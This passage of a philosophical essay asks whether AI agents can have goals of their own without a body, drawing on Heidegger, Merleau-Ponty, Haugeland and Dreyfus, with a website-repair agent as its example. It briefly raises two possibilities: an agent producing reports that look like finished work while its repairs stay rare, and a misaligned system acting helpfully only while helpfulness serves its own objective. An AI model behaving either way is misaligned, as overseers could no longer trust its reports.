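# Can artificial systems have goals of their own without a body or a world?

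## What the question asks

Philosophers of mind and AI theorists disagree about whether an artificial system can have goals of its own. Some philosophers think nothing can matter to a system, and so nothing can move it to act for its own sake, unless it has a body, a life it can lose, or a world it cares about. Others think a goal is an internal state with a certain function, and that software could have such a state. The dispute is older than the digital computer. In 1928, as Ziemke (2003) recounts in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that a machine follows its human builders' rules, whereas a living thing is in effect its own plan.

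### A website repaired overnight

Suppose an operator tells a language-model agent (a language model run in a loop with memory and tools to carry out tasks with many steps) to keep a website running. While the operator is asleep, the checkout page starts to fail. The agent reads the alerts and logs and finds that a recent update pointed one component at a software version that does not exist. It reverses the update, checks that orders go through again, and leaves the operator a note. Does the agent want the site to stay up?

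The case is somewhat ahead of common practice. TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* describes this kind of night as "aspirational for many teams", though already taking shape in some live systems. It quotes a co-founder of the vendor Komodor, who says his product settles around 30% of cases alone. Academic test results are less favourable. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of live web applications for about ninety minutes, ran them every two minutes on the accumulated alerts, and injected around sixty overlapping faults. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for noticing faults and tracing their causes. In the main runs, no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults in the four to twelve minutes before each one expired. This was a deliberate stress test of two models on less than $8 a run, so it is weak evidence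 about the strongest systems. Tian and colleagues report that the best agents succeed at mitigation 78.5% of the time when faults come one at a time, as in the 90 problems of *SREGym* (2026). The work is long either way. In *Incident-Arena*, a similar test by Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), agents took 68 steps on average and used 4.0 million tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes.

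### Acting towards a goal, having one, and caring about it

In the question about the website, "want" can mean three things, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering the question with different meanings in mind.

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that adjusts to reach or keep an end state, whatever explains the adjustment. In one of the runs by Tian and colleagues, the coding agent Claude Code faced the fault described above. It made two configuration changes that did not help, submitted a patch that the test's safety layer rejected, and only then reversed the update, too late to count. It changed its means while pursuing the same end. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine one attempt to measure this kind of behaviour. On this definition, a decision is goal-directed, relative to some measure of success, to the extent that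 the hypothesis "it is optimising that measure" predicts the decision well. In the standard example, a mouse that turns at random in a maze gets the lowest score, and one that always takes the uniquely best turn towards the cheese gets the highest. The definition does not depend on what goes on inside the mouse, and Rajcic and Søgaard also apply it to a language model on a server.

However, they doubt that any such measure is objective, and their reasons also apply to the website case. A mouse that runs for the cheese may want that piece, any food, or relief from hunger, and it would make the same run in each case. Likewise, the agent may be directed at a working site, at silencing the alerts, or at producing text that looks like a finished job. As faults increased in the runs by Tian and colleagues, one agent went from 3.9 incident reports per invocation to 35.5, while its repairs stayed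 rare. This behavior fits both "keep the site up" and "document the outage", though there may simply have been more to report. Failure does not settle the matter either, because a system can be directed at a goal it cannot reach.

Saying that a system has a goal goes further than saying it behaves as if it had one, because it implies that something in the system sets the goal and explains the behaviour. The standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls it, holds that an action is intentional when the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way. Most defenders of this theory are realists, who hold that it is correct to attribute mental states to a system only if it really contains states with the right content. Daniel Dennett's more permissive instrumentalism holds that attributing mental states is appropriate when doing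 so supports successful predictions, which leaves little difference between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. The difference matters to anyone who has to trust the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objective may still act helpfully as long as helpful behaviour serves that objective.

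Another issue is whether the system cares if the goal is met. If the site stays down until noon, the shop loses sales and the operator may lose her job, but it is not obvious that the agent loses anything. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that an "uncaring" algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent, provided that it achieves its goals effectively. They may well be right about intelligence, but motivation is the harder issue. Motivation here means whatever in a system makes some outcomes matter to it and moves it to act on them. For Ma and Narayanan, it is enough that the system ranks states as better or worse and moves toward the better ones. Their opponents reply that such a ranking is not motivation unless the system has something at stake in the outcome.

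A system can also be self-directed, meaning that it sets, ranks or drops its own goals rather than only pursuing those it is given. The website agent does a little of this. It breaks "keep the site running" into smaller tasks, and when several things fail at once it has to decide which to deal with first. But it does all this to follow an instruction, and nobody expects it to abandon the website for a different goal. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe attempts to go further with "autotelic" agents, which generate their own goals. Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, has a component that keeps proposing harder tasks for it. Even so, Millière and Buckner conclude that language-model agents fall short of full autonomy because their behaviour still depends on a prompt that a human wrote.

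Self-direction and caring can each occur without the other. A nurse does not choose the ward's aims but may care very much whether the patients live. A program that picks its next task at random from a list it generated sets its own tasks in a weak sense, but presumably cares about none of them.

### What is inside the agent

A language model is a mathematical function, typically with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, it returns a probability $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ for every token that could come next. Ordinary software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. In the first stage of training, engineers adjust the weights so that the function gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text. Ma and Narayanan observe that this kind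 of prediction does not rank anything as better or worse. A model at this stage can continue a sentence about a crashed website as readily as one about a working website.

The agent is the model plus the software around it. The software gives the model the instruction, the latest alerts and a list of available tools. When the model outputs a command, the software executes it and feeds the result back as new text. Memory is usually stored outside the model, in files or a database. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, each invocation ran as a fresh process lasting under two minutes, and only a folder of saved files carried over to the next. It is therefore hard to say which part would have the goal, since the weights do not change overnight, each process soon ends, and the folder does nothing by itself. Someone who attributes a goal to "the agent" has to mean the model, software and files together.

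In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a scoring procedure returns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. The reward may come from human judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check. Ma and Narayanan divide this process into valuation, which tells good states from bad ones, and optimisation, which moves towards the good ones. In a press release carried by Business News This Week, *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, the company ResolveAI claims that reinforcement learning alone raised the pass rate of its outage-investigating model from 6.9% to 38.8%.

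Reward normally exists only during training, so a deployed agent receives none when the website recovers. It acts on dispositions that earlier rewards left in its weights. We therefore can't infer from the training method that the agent pursues reward, or that it has any goal.

### Four kinds of body

People who say that goals need a body mean different things by "body". Ziemke distinguished six notions of embodiment in the literature. The broadest requires only that a system and its surroundings can each disturb the other. He notes that a granite outcrop in the Antarctic wind meets this requirement, because the wind wears at the rock and the rock diverts the wind. Four narrower kinds of body are enough to cover the arguments about goals. A physical body is a material thing in space. A sensorimotor body also senses and moves. A living body keeps itself in existence as a distinct thing by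 producing and renewing its own parts. A virtual body is simulated by a computer, along with an environment that has its own physics.

| | Physical | Sensorimotor | Living | Virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server running the website agent | yes | doubtful | no | no |
| Wheeled robot | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Simulated animal | only the computer that runs it | inside the simulation | no | yes |

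Sensorimotor embodiment is "doubtful" here because the agent does take readings from the servers and change their state. Ziemke declined to treat sensorimotor embodiment as a separate notion because he found it hard to say how sensors and motors differ from any other channel of influence. A log file is not a sense organ in ordinary usage, but anyone whose argument depends on the difference should explain it.

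The bacterium can do the least of the four, but it is the only one with a living body. Anyone who requires life therefore excludes the robot as well as the server, and adding wheels and cameras to a language model would not make it qualify. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, go further and argue that embodiment is the continual renegotiation of the body's own function, design and integrity, rather than having a body or moving one through space. They accept the odd consequence that a program unable to move through physical space could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

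### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

"Goals need a body" might mean that no possible system could have goals without one. A single coherent counterexample, even an imagined one, would refute that. Or it might mean that nobody will in practice manage to build a system with goals any other way, which is a prediction about engineering that thought experiments can do little to test. Ma and Narayanan distinguish the two claims. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is so hard to build, but they deny that embodiment is necessary. Some remarks that sound like claims of principle are about practice. For example, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a passage that Ziemke quotes, called the odds against a bodiless neural network generalising as people do "overwhelming", which makes it very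 unlikely but not impossible.

Evidence for the stronger claim is hard to find. The only things that indisputably have goals of their own are animals, whose bodies are physical, living, and able to sense and move. Because these features always occur together, it is hard to tell which of them, if any, are essential. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, faces the same problem with general intelligence, since humans are its only known instance, and counts a feature as a requirement only if no system could meet the definition without it. This test is sensible, but it works only for people who already agree on a definition, and most of the dispute about goals is over how to define them.

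Sufficiency is a separate question from necessity, and Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, asks both about physical bodies. The granite outcrop shows that a physical body is not enough for goals, or for a mind of any sort. It also raises a problem for Ma and Narayanan, who define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world and call it sufficient for intelligence. Taken literally, their claim implies that the rock is intelligent. They presumably mean that embodiment is sufficient for an agent to be intelligent, and an agent, on their definition, already senses its environment and acts on it.

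### The argument that most critics share

For all their differences, the main arguments against machine goals have the same skeleton:

- A system has goals of its own only if something matters to it.
- Something matters to a system only if the system has X.
- The machine lacks X.
- So the machine has no goals of its own.

The conclusion follows provided that "matters" keeps one meaning throughout, but it is easy to accept the premise in a thin sense of the word and then draw the conclusion in a thicker one. In the thin sense, an outcome matters to a system if the system sorts outcomes into better and worse and acts on the sorting. Almost anyone can grant that goals require this much, but the website agent arguably meets that requirement, and it is hard to see why X should be anything as demanding as a life. In the thicker sense, an outcome matters only if the system itself stands to gain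 or lose by it. Bodies and lives then look relevant, but the opening premise needs a defence, because it is no longer obvious that having a goal requires so much.

Phenomenologists, who start from the structure of lived experience, take X to be what Martin Heidegger called being-in-the-world, which means existing in a web of meaningful things, tasks and roles, and not merely being located in space. For enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the self-maintaining activity of living or life-like systems, X is a precarious existence that would break down without the system's own continuing activity. Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Barandiaran and Almendros apply enactivist conditions to current language models and conclude that the models are not agents at all. On the affective view, developed most by the neuroscientist Antonio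 Damasio, X is feeling rooted in homeostasis, which keeps internal variables such as energy or temperature within the range a body needs.

Supporters of the other two positions reject the argument. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of, so they think a machine with a state that functions as a desire has everything a goal requires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues along these lines that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language-model agents can have both. Those who think an environment is enough, including Ma and Narayanan, do accept a version of X. They identify it with grounding, the link between a system's symbols or internal states and things outside them, and they think an agent can get it by acting in a digital environment and registering what happens.

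## Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Haugeland: purposes need a world that matters

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger set out to explain what it means for anything to be. Critics of AI have drawn on the book for half a century because it gives a detailed account of what purposes are and who can have them. On that account, every purpose can be traced back to someone who is trying to live in a certain way. A machine that is not trying to live in any way could serve other people's purposes but would have none of its own.

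### The hammer and what it is for

A carpenter uses a hammer for hammering, hammers to fasten something, and fastens it to protect against bad weather. For Heidegger, this chain ends with sheltering people, because shelter is one of the ways a person can live, whereas a nail is useful for something else. He calls such an endpoint a "for-the-sake-of-which", and he calls the kind of being that has one Dasein (in ordinary German, "existence"). In practice, Dasein means human beings, considered as beings for whom their own existence is an issue.

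Dreyfus and many later readers take a for-the-sake-of-which to be a way of being someone, such as a carpenter or a parent. It differs from an everyday goal, such as finishing a roof, because a carpenter never finishes being a carpenter. She keeps it up, well or badly, through one roof after another. Cerbone (2026), in *Heidegger on Being-in-the-World*, uses his own job as the example. An identity card does not make him a professor in the relevant sense. To understand himself as one, he has to understand classes, students, grading, deans and the university they all belong to, so understanding who he is already involves understanding a world.

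Heidegger also thinks that the whole comes before the parts. A workshop, whose contents all refer to one another, is "earlier" than any single tool, since a hammer without nails, boards or builders would only be a weight on a stick. This is why Heideggerians distrust the idea that value is a score attached to neutral facts. Cerbone describes a 1919 lecture in which Heidegger asked his students to attend to the lectern. They saw the place where the lecturer stands, rather than a brown box to which they then assigned the value of being good for lecturing. Reinforcement learning looks rather like the picture he rejected, because a scoring procedure attaches numbers to states that one can describe without them. But Heidegger was describing how things appear to people, which does not by itself show that no system could come to have ends in another way.

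The website agent reverses an update so that a component will load, so that the checkout works, so that the shop can take orders. Orders keep the operator in business, and she wants to stay in business because she is a shopkeeper, or because she has children to support. The agent may carry out its steps more reliably than she would. On Heidegger's account, though, the chain of purposes ends in her, and the agent's role in it is closer to the hammer's than to the carpenter's.

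### Care, mood and death

Heidegger uses the word care (*Sorge*) for the structure that makes such ends possible. Care in this sense is not a feeling of concern, and a callous or idle person has it as much as anyone else. It has three aspects, corresponding to future, past and present, which he thinks cannot exist apart. The carpenter is always ahead of herself, because she acts in view of what she might become or fail to become. She is already in a situation she did not choose, with a native language, a trade that other people invented and a certain temper. And most of the time she is absorbed in whatever is at hand, such as a nail that keeps bending. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* entry explains, her being is at stake throughout, because she could take up another role, accept or avoid responsibility for the one she has, or decide not to be at all.

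Mood is the part of Heidegger's account that bears most directly on motivation. For Heidegger, moods let things matter. To someone who is afraid, things stand out as threats, as under threat, or as possible protection. A bored carpenter and a frightened one can agree on every measurement of a loose beam, but only the frightened one moves. The Heidegger scholar Sacha Golob, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that before anyone can calculate what to do, the options must already have some value for her, and calculation alone does not supply that value.

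Heidegger's main evidence is the breakdown that occurs in the mood he calls anxiety, which William Blattner compares to depression. In this mood, the affordances of the world show up as "of no consequence". An anxious carpenter still knows what a hammer is for and could explain it to an apprentice, but feels no pull towards using it. Someone can therefore know what things are for without those things mattering to them. This explains why a system that can describe a shopkeeper's worries in detail need not share them. A functionalist can accept all of this, however, and add that a state has a functional role if losing it changes what a person does.

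Heidegger connects death to care because care is finite. He distinguishes perishing, in which an organism stops functioning, from demise, the event that ends a person's experiences and social roles. He reserves "death" for a third thing, the possibility that existing as Dasein becomes impossible. Being-towards-death means living in view of that possibility. Because her possibilities are limited, the carpenter gives up other lives by living this one, and nothing guarantees that she chose the right role.

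Scholars disagree about what Heidegger's being-towards-death adds to the ordinary fact that people die. Blattner and Iain Thomson take death to be the collapse of the projects that make someone who she is, which she may survive. Stephen Mulhall thinks it is a person's ordinary end, regarded as a possibility she faces throughout her life. Herman Philipse dismisses the distinction between death and demise as a play on words. If being-towards-death requires an organism that can perish, software cannot have it. If it requires commitments that can collapse, the answer depends on whether software has any commitments.

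### The argument in seven steps

Heidegger did not state an argument against machine goals, but one can be put together from these materials:

1. A system has goals of its own only if something matters to it.
2. Things matter to a system only through their place in a web of things that are for one another, like hammer, nail and roof.
3. Such a web matters to someone only if it leads back to a for-the-sake-of-which, a way of being that she is trying to live out.
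4. Only a being with care, whose own existence is an issue for it, has a for-the-sake-of-which.
5. Care requires moods, an inherited situation and possibilities that can run out.
6. Existing computer systems lack these.
7. So existing computer systems have no goals of their own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but step 6 is a claim about current technology and could become false. Steps 2 and 3 are the main philosophical claims, and Heidegger supports them by describing how adult humans deal with tools, institutions and each other. His descriptions are very good, but they are evidence only about humans.

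The case for step 3 also has a gap. Heidegger says that the chain ends in a way of being because another useful item would only raise the question of what that item is for. This rules out a chain that ends in a tool, but not obviously one that ends in being fed, or in a working website, if the system simply goes for that state and stops there. A Heideggerian will answer that such an ending is merely the last entry in a list, and gives nobody a reason to care how things turn out. That answer relies on the thick sense of "matters", in which the system itself stands to gain or lose. It explains what the thick sense involves but doesn't show that every goal requires it.

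### How the body drops out

None of the seven steps mentions a body, and this is faithful to Heidegger. In section 23 of *Being and Time*, he observes that gloves have to fit a left or a right hand, while there are no left-handed hammers. In the same passage he says that our bodily nature "hides a whole problematic of its own" and declines to treat it. *Heidegger's Ghost*, an article in the magazine Philosophy Now, argues that he left the body out on purpose because he didn't want anyone to think of a human being as a physical thing with a soul added. Keki complains in *On Spatiality and the Problem of the Body* that the result is an account of human space with no plausible place for anything material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also counts this as a weakness.

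Decades later, Heidegger did take up the subject in *Zollikon Seminars*. He says that we can have a body at all because we are already directed towards things that address us, and that we do not start out with a body and get front and behind, left and right from it. So having a body, in the human sense, presupposes a world.

In his lectures of 1929–30, *The Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics*, Heidegger said that a stone has no world, an animal is "poor in world", and human beings form a world. He drew on the biology of von Uexküll. A lizard seeks out a warm rock to lie on, but on Heidegger's account the rock is not there for the lizard as a rock. A bee will go on sucking honey after an experimenter has cut away its abdomen, while the honey runs out behind it. Heidegger concluded that the honey drives the bee, but the bee never encounters it as something present, or as too much.

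Heidegger holds that the lizard and the bee lack a world in the full sense, although they have living bodies that sense and move, so he cannot think that a living body is sufficient for having a world. He also does not argue that a living body is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he leaves open whether beings other than humans share our kind of being. Anyone who cites him for the claim that software cannot have purposes because it has no body therefore needs a premise that he does not supply.

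### Merleau-Ponty and the patient who never went for a walk

The usual source for the body's role is Maurice Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). He thought that our most basic way of being directed at things is bodily. When someone reaches for a cup, her hand opens to the right width and turns to the right angle without her working out where her hand or the cup is. Merleau-Ponty called this motor intentionality. It is directed at the cup and can succeed or miss, but it does not consist in having a thought about the cup. A hammer shows up for a carpenter as something to use because she can reach it and has the bodily skill to hold it, so for him her world depends on her body from the start.

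Merleau-Ponty's central evidence is a patient called Schneider. A shell splinter had injured the back of Schneider's head in the First World War, and the psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein studied him for years. With his eyes shut, Schneider could slap at a mosquito that was biting him. If a doctor touched the same spot and asked him to point to it, he could do so only after moving his body to find the place. He earned a living making wallets, but he did not sing or whistle to himself, and he went out only on errands, never for a walk. He passed Goldstein's house without recognising it unless he had set out to go there.

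Merleau-Ponty attributed Schneider's difficulties to a weakened "intentional arc" rather than to the loss of any single faculty, such as sight or intelligence. He proposed that in a healthy person this arc underlies perception, movement and desire. It lets her experience her past, her future, the people around her and her physical and moral situation together, as a field of things she might do. Schneider could still act on the task in front of him, but he no longer saw other possibilities in his surroundings.

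Schneider closely resembles the website agent. He was competent at errands and adjusted his means to his ends, so his behaviour was goal-directed. But he fell short of self-direction, because other ends no longer occurred to him. If Merleau-Ponty is right, a system could keep getting better at assigned tasks without coming any closer to having purposes of its own.

Schneider's case less clearly shows that purposes need a body. He still had a living body that could sense and move, so having one was not enough to preserve what he lost. The damage was to his brain, and someone who thinks of the mind as a set of functions will say that he lost one of them. People with locked-in syndrome also pose a difficulty, because they can move little more than their eyes but still want things and tell others about it. Merleau-Ponty could plausibly reply that they acquired their world through years of moving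 about in it, but this would make a moving body necessary for acquiring purposes, not for continuing to have them. The evidence is also old and depends heavily on one man. The neurologist Georg Goldenberg has suggested that Schneider learned to show his examiners the symptoms they were looking for.

Later phenomenologists have shifted the emphasis from movement to vulnerability. In *Algorithms, language, and poetry*, Trotta and Turillazzi Fornés (2026) distinguish functional from lived embodiment. A robot that senses and moves has functional embodiment. Engineers gave it a body to serve their objectives, and they evaluate its surroundings in terms of performance. Humans have lived embodiment, which involves mortality, feeling and exposure to other people. On this view, better hands would do little to give a robot goals of its own. It would need to have something to lose, so that its own situation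 could hurt it.

### Haugeland: computers don't give a damn

John Haugeland, an American philosopher who had studied with Dreyfus, applied this tradition to AI. His essay "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) is about why the programs of the time could not follow ordinary stories, but it ends with a claim about motivation, that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

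Haugeland's method was to ask how much a reader has to bring to a text before any part of it makes sense. Sometimes a fixed set of rules is enough. Moving a piece of wood across a board counts as a queen move only given the rules of chess and the moves already made. Ordinary sentences require more. If someone says that she left her raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet, we know that "it" is the raincoat because wet coats need somewhere to drip, not because of the grammar. (Dreyfus separately argued from this difficulty that a machine without needs cannot tell what is relevant.) In a detective story, the reader also has to anticipate how the plot might turn out before she can tell which remarks were clues.

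Haugeland's last requirement for understanding a story, which he called existential holism, is that the reader draw on her own life. Stories are full of guilt, folly, self-respect and achievement, and he argued that only a being that cares who it is, as something that endures, can care about those. He wrote that machines have no personality, so nothing can really matter to them, but he limited this claim to machines "(at present)".

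In *Haugeland's understanding* (*Continental Philosophy Review*), Lemelin (2025) rereads Haugeland's 1979 essay with language models in mind and finds that they now appear to meet every demand except the existential one. ChatGPT identifies the raincoat as the wet item and explains why the other reading would be odd. The researchers behind the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of such ambiguous pronouns, have conceded that language models have beaten it. In 1979 Haugeland could point to failures and explain them partly by the absence of care, but a defender today has fewer failures to explain.

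### Commitment and responsibility

Haugeland later gave an argument in "Authentic Intentionality" (2002) that does not depend on what programs fail to do. He went over it again in an interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). He starts by asking how any state can be about anything. A road sign is about the next town because people give it that meaning, but some states must have meaning that does not come from elsewhere. Haugeland called this original intentionality. He held that a state can be about a thing only if it can be right or wrong about that thing, and only if the thing itself determines which.

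Haugeland uses science as his example. Researchers have experimental procedures that produce results, and theories that rule some results out. When an experiment produces a result that the theory rules out, the two conflict. A researcher who recorded both but didn't care about the conflict would not be doing science. Haugeland concluded that the ability to be right or wrong about the world depends on people who commit themselves to getting it right and take responsibility when they don't.

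Haugeland distinguished two levels of responsibility. Ordinarily a scientist takes responsibility by repeating the experiment or repairing the calculation. When years of honest effort fail, she has to face the possibility that her whole approach is mistaken and that she should give it up, along with her standing as an expert in it. Haugeland thought this second level was what Heidegger meant by owning one's existence.

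Applied to goals, the argument would imply that the website agent has the goal of keeping the site up only if some state in it is about the site. If the state is about the site only because the programmers and the operator read it that way, the goal is theirs. For the goal to be its own, the agent would have to be committed to getting the site right, so that a failed repair was its own failure and not just an event.

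A system that records a contradiction and carries on unaffected does seem to lack something, and it is reasonable to call that a lack of commitment. But a commitment to resolving a conflict between theory and result is already about the theory and the result. The account therefore seems circular, because a system would need meaningful states to be committed and commitment to have meaningful states. Haugeland could reply that the two arise together in a community that trains its members in both. That may be true of humans, but it gives us no test for something that arose in another way.

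Haugeland's reason for ruling out computers is the weakest part of his argument. In the Haugeland and Pagondiotis interview, he says that people can refuse the rules they are given, whereas a machine cannot refuse to execute its highest-priority program. He calls the suggestion that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule "absurd, and even vile", and he is "quite confident" that computational machines cannot take responsibility. In 1979 he had qualified his view of computers with "at present", but he no longer does.

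Yet in his previous answer, Haugeland had rejected John Searle's Chinese room, the thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Haugeland objected that nobody had ever claimed that the processor understands Chinese, only that the whole system does. By the same reasoning, a processor's inability to refuse its code does not show that the system cannot refuse an instruction. When a language model declines a request, every line of its code runs as usual, just as a conscientious objector's nerve cells still follow the laws of chemistry. The refusal may express no responsibility, but Haugeland's reason does not show this.

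### A body, or something to lose?

Haugeland also believed in embodiment. In the same interview he says that much of our grasp of the world, such as the skill of riding a bicycle or eating with a knife and fork, has no intellectual content. He also says that the early AI researchers' neglect of perception and action was a deeper fault than their trouble with common sense. This argument from skill is separate from his argument about giving a damn. It is about how a system keeps in touch with its surroundings, so it would count in favour of a dexterous robot even if the robot cared about nothing.

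The argument from responsibility requires a self that lasts, commitments that could fail, and a stake in whether they do. Lemelin is explicit that by death Haugeland meant the breakdown of a way of life and of the sense of self that goes with it, rather than the end of an organism. He quotes Haugeland's question about who a scientist is, professionally, once her specialty has died. She is healthy, but she has lost the thing she was trying to be. A system without a physical body of its own could also die in this sense if it had a way of life to lose.

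Some popular versions of Haugeland's argument blur this. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) argues that we die if we get things wrong, whereas computers do not care where their next hour of electricity comes from. This argument makes survival the stake. It is different from Haugeland's, and perhaps better, but it belongs to a theory of life rather than a theory of who one is. The essay also suggests that repeated selection among AI systems might one day produce machines that care, so it does not treat the barrier as insurmountable in principle.

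For present agents, the answer is much the same on either version. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, only a folder of files carried over between runs, so it is hard to find anything that could have staked itself on the website. Longer memory alone would not change this, since a diary can last for years without having a stake in what it contains.

### Are language models closer to Heidegger's world?

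Lemelin's own contribution is a transformative view of care, on which care changes every other capacity. He rejects what he calls an additive view, on which a language model has most of what a human reader has and engineers might supply care as a missing component. On his reading of Haugeland, human reading and machine text-processing are different capacities that happen to produce similar text, rather than two ways of doing the same thing, as bird and aeroplane flight are commonly said to be. He argues that things do not show up for a language model as the things they are, because nothing is at stake for it and it has no world that could fall apart.

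The position is coherent, but it makes indifference very hard to detect. If caring and uncaring systems can produce the same text, the text is not evidence of either, so Lemelin has to assume that language models do not care. He writes of their "demonstrated indifference" and cites a lawsuit in which a mother says that a chatbot led her son to kill himself. Such an outcome could come from indifference, but it could equally come from poor training, and people who care a great deal also fail to see what is at stake in a conversation. He is probably right about current models, but the evidence for this is more in how they are built and run than in what they write.

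Some of Heidegger's readers draw nearly the opposite lesson. *Being-in-the-World-Model*, a blog post from the online Millerman School, discusses the common view in the AI industry that language models are a first step and that deeper intelligence will come from "world models", which learn how objects and scenes behave physically. The post argues that Heidegger's account implies the reverse. Google DeepMind's Genie and similar systems simulate things within a world, whereas Heidegger's world is the background of meaning that lets a thing show up as a lectern or a debt, and that background is much more present in language than in physics. A physics model could predict the fall of the hammer exactly without containing anything about roofs, wages or apprentices, while a language model has learned from what people have written about all of them. The post also notes that language models' responses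 change with the urgency or tone of a prompt, and asks whether this might be analogous to mood.

This is a good point about meaning, and it fits what Heidegger says about everyday life, in which people mostly do and say what anyone would. He calls the talk that goes with this "idle talk" and describes it as "understanding everything without previously making the thing one's own". That describes language models very well, and the blog post itself concedes that they mostly produce idle talk.

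The description also shows what a language model lacks. For Heidegger, a person who goes along with what anyone says is evading the question of how she herself will live, and a language model has no such question to evade. The appeal to language is also weaker than it looks. The post relies on the phrase "the house of Being", which comes from Heidegger's later work. In *Being and Time*, language is derivative and depends on a more basic ability to pick out what is significant while dealing with things. As for mood, a model that is sensitive to an urgent tone has registered how things matter to the writer, but the anxious carpenter could do that even on a day when nothing mattered to her. Language models may have taken in more of the human web of purposes than any earlier machine, but that does not give them a place in it from which some outcomes are better for them.

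### Infants, animals and the reach of the argument

A newborn turns her head towards the breast, and cries if she does not get it. She has no role, no idea of herself as anyone, and no grasp of what hammers or houses are for. If every goal had to lead back to a way of being someone, as step 3 claims, she would not want milk. An article in Epoché Magazine describes a baby gradually developing a world of possibilities through trial and error with food, toys and carers. This is surely right, but then the wanting seems to come first and the world to develop around it. The gradual account is also awkward for Lemelin, who denies that care can be reached by adding one ability to another, since every adult who has care started without it.

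The same point applies to animals, since a dog can dig for a bone but will never acquire a role or a career. Heidegger calls animals "poor in world", which at least places the dog between the stone and the carpenter. Haugeland says that the original intentionality he describes belongs, "so far as we know", to humans alone. Either could insist that the dog has only drives and no goals. But "goal" would then be a technical term for something that most goal-seeking creatures lack, and lacking it would not set computers apart from those creatures.

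The idea of transformation offers a better answer, with a more modest conclusion. Lemelin takes it from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who used it to compare humans with other animals. Boyle accepts that animals perceive and desire, but holds that perception and desire take a different form in a creature that can reason. If we treat goals the same way, a dog's goals are one form and human purposes are another, which depends on a world, a self-understanding and the possibility of failing at one's own life. This comparison leaves open a third form in machines, but it means we cannot assume that an agent that keeps a website running is doing what a proud engineer does when she keeps one running.

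The phenomenological argument is therefore strong for human purposes but weak for goals in general. That weakness only slightly helps the case that the website agent has goals. The newborn and the dog have goals without a world, but those goals have some other basis. The newborn is hungry and will die if nobody feeds her. Something makes milk matter to her before she is anyone in particular, and the agent seems to lack that too.

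## Dreyfus: without needs a machine cannot tell what is relevant

The newborn's hunger makes milk matter to her and makes the breast stand out from everything else in the room. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, made the second effect central to a case against AI that he had been developing since the 1960s. He argued that a system without needs cannot tell which facts are relevant to what it is doing, so it will fail at ordinary tasks however much it knows. Brey (2001) observes that Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty wrote about technology in rather general terms, whereas Dreyfus reached specific conclusions about AI. Because his conclusions were specific, events could prove them wrong. He was also writing about a kind of significance that people share with animals, so the newborn and the dog are not a problem for his argument.

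### One change and ten thousand facts

Suppose a shop's computer stores ten thousand facts about the business, and the shop moves its stock to a new warehouse. Delivery times change. Shipping prices may change too, as may the home page's promise that orders placed before noon leave the same day. A blue mug is still blue, and its price stays the same unless the new rent forces prices up. An employee sees most of this at once without thinking about the mug's colour. A program needs some way to get the same result.

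A program could check all ten thousand facts after every change, but it would also have to check combinations of them, because facts often matter together. The noon promise, for example, fails because of the new distance combined with the driver's timetable. Ten thousand facts make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. A program that went through them all would still need a way to recognise which ones were relevant to the move.

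This is the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the name in 1969 for the narrower problem of how to state in logic that an action leaves most things unchanged, without listing them all. Later researchers largely solved that problem. Dreyfus was concerned with the wider problem of how a system finds the facts that matter now and ignores the rest.

Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames. A frame for a birthday party would list what normally matters there, such as presents and cake, and leave out the wallpaper. But the program must first identify the situation as a birthday party. Cake and balloons could also mean that a bakery is opening. With another frame, the program might check the sign over the door to distinguish the two, but it would need a reason to use that frame and to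 check the sign rather than the carpet. It needs the right frame to pick out the relevant facts, but it can't choose that frame without already having identified them.

The regress is a serious problem for any program that decides relevance only by choosing among stored rules. The regress stops if, at some level, a system responds to its whole situation without first choosing what to look at. Dreyfus thought people and animals do this.

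### Why the chalk dust goes unnoticed

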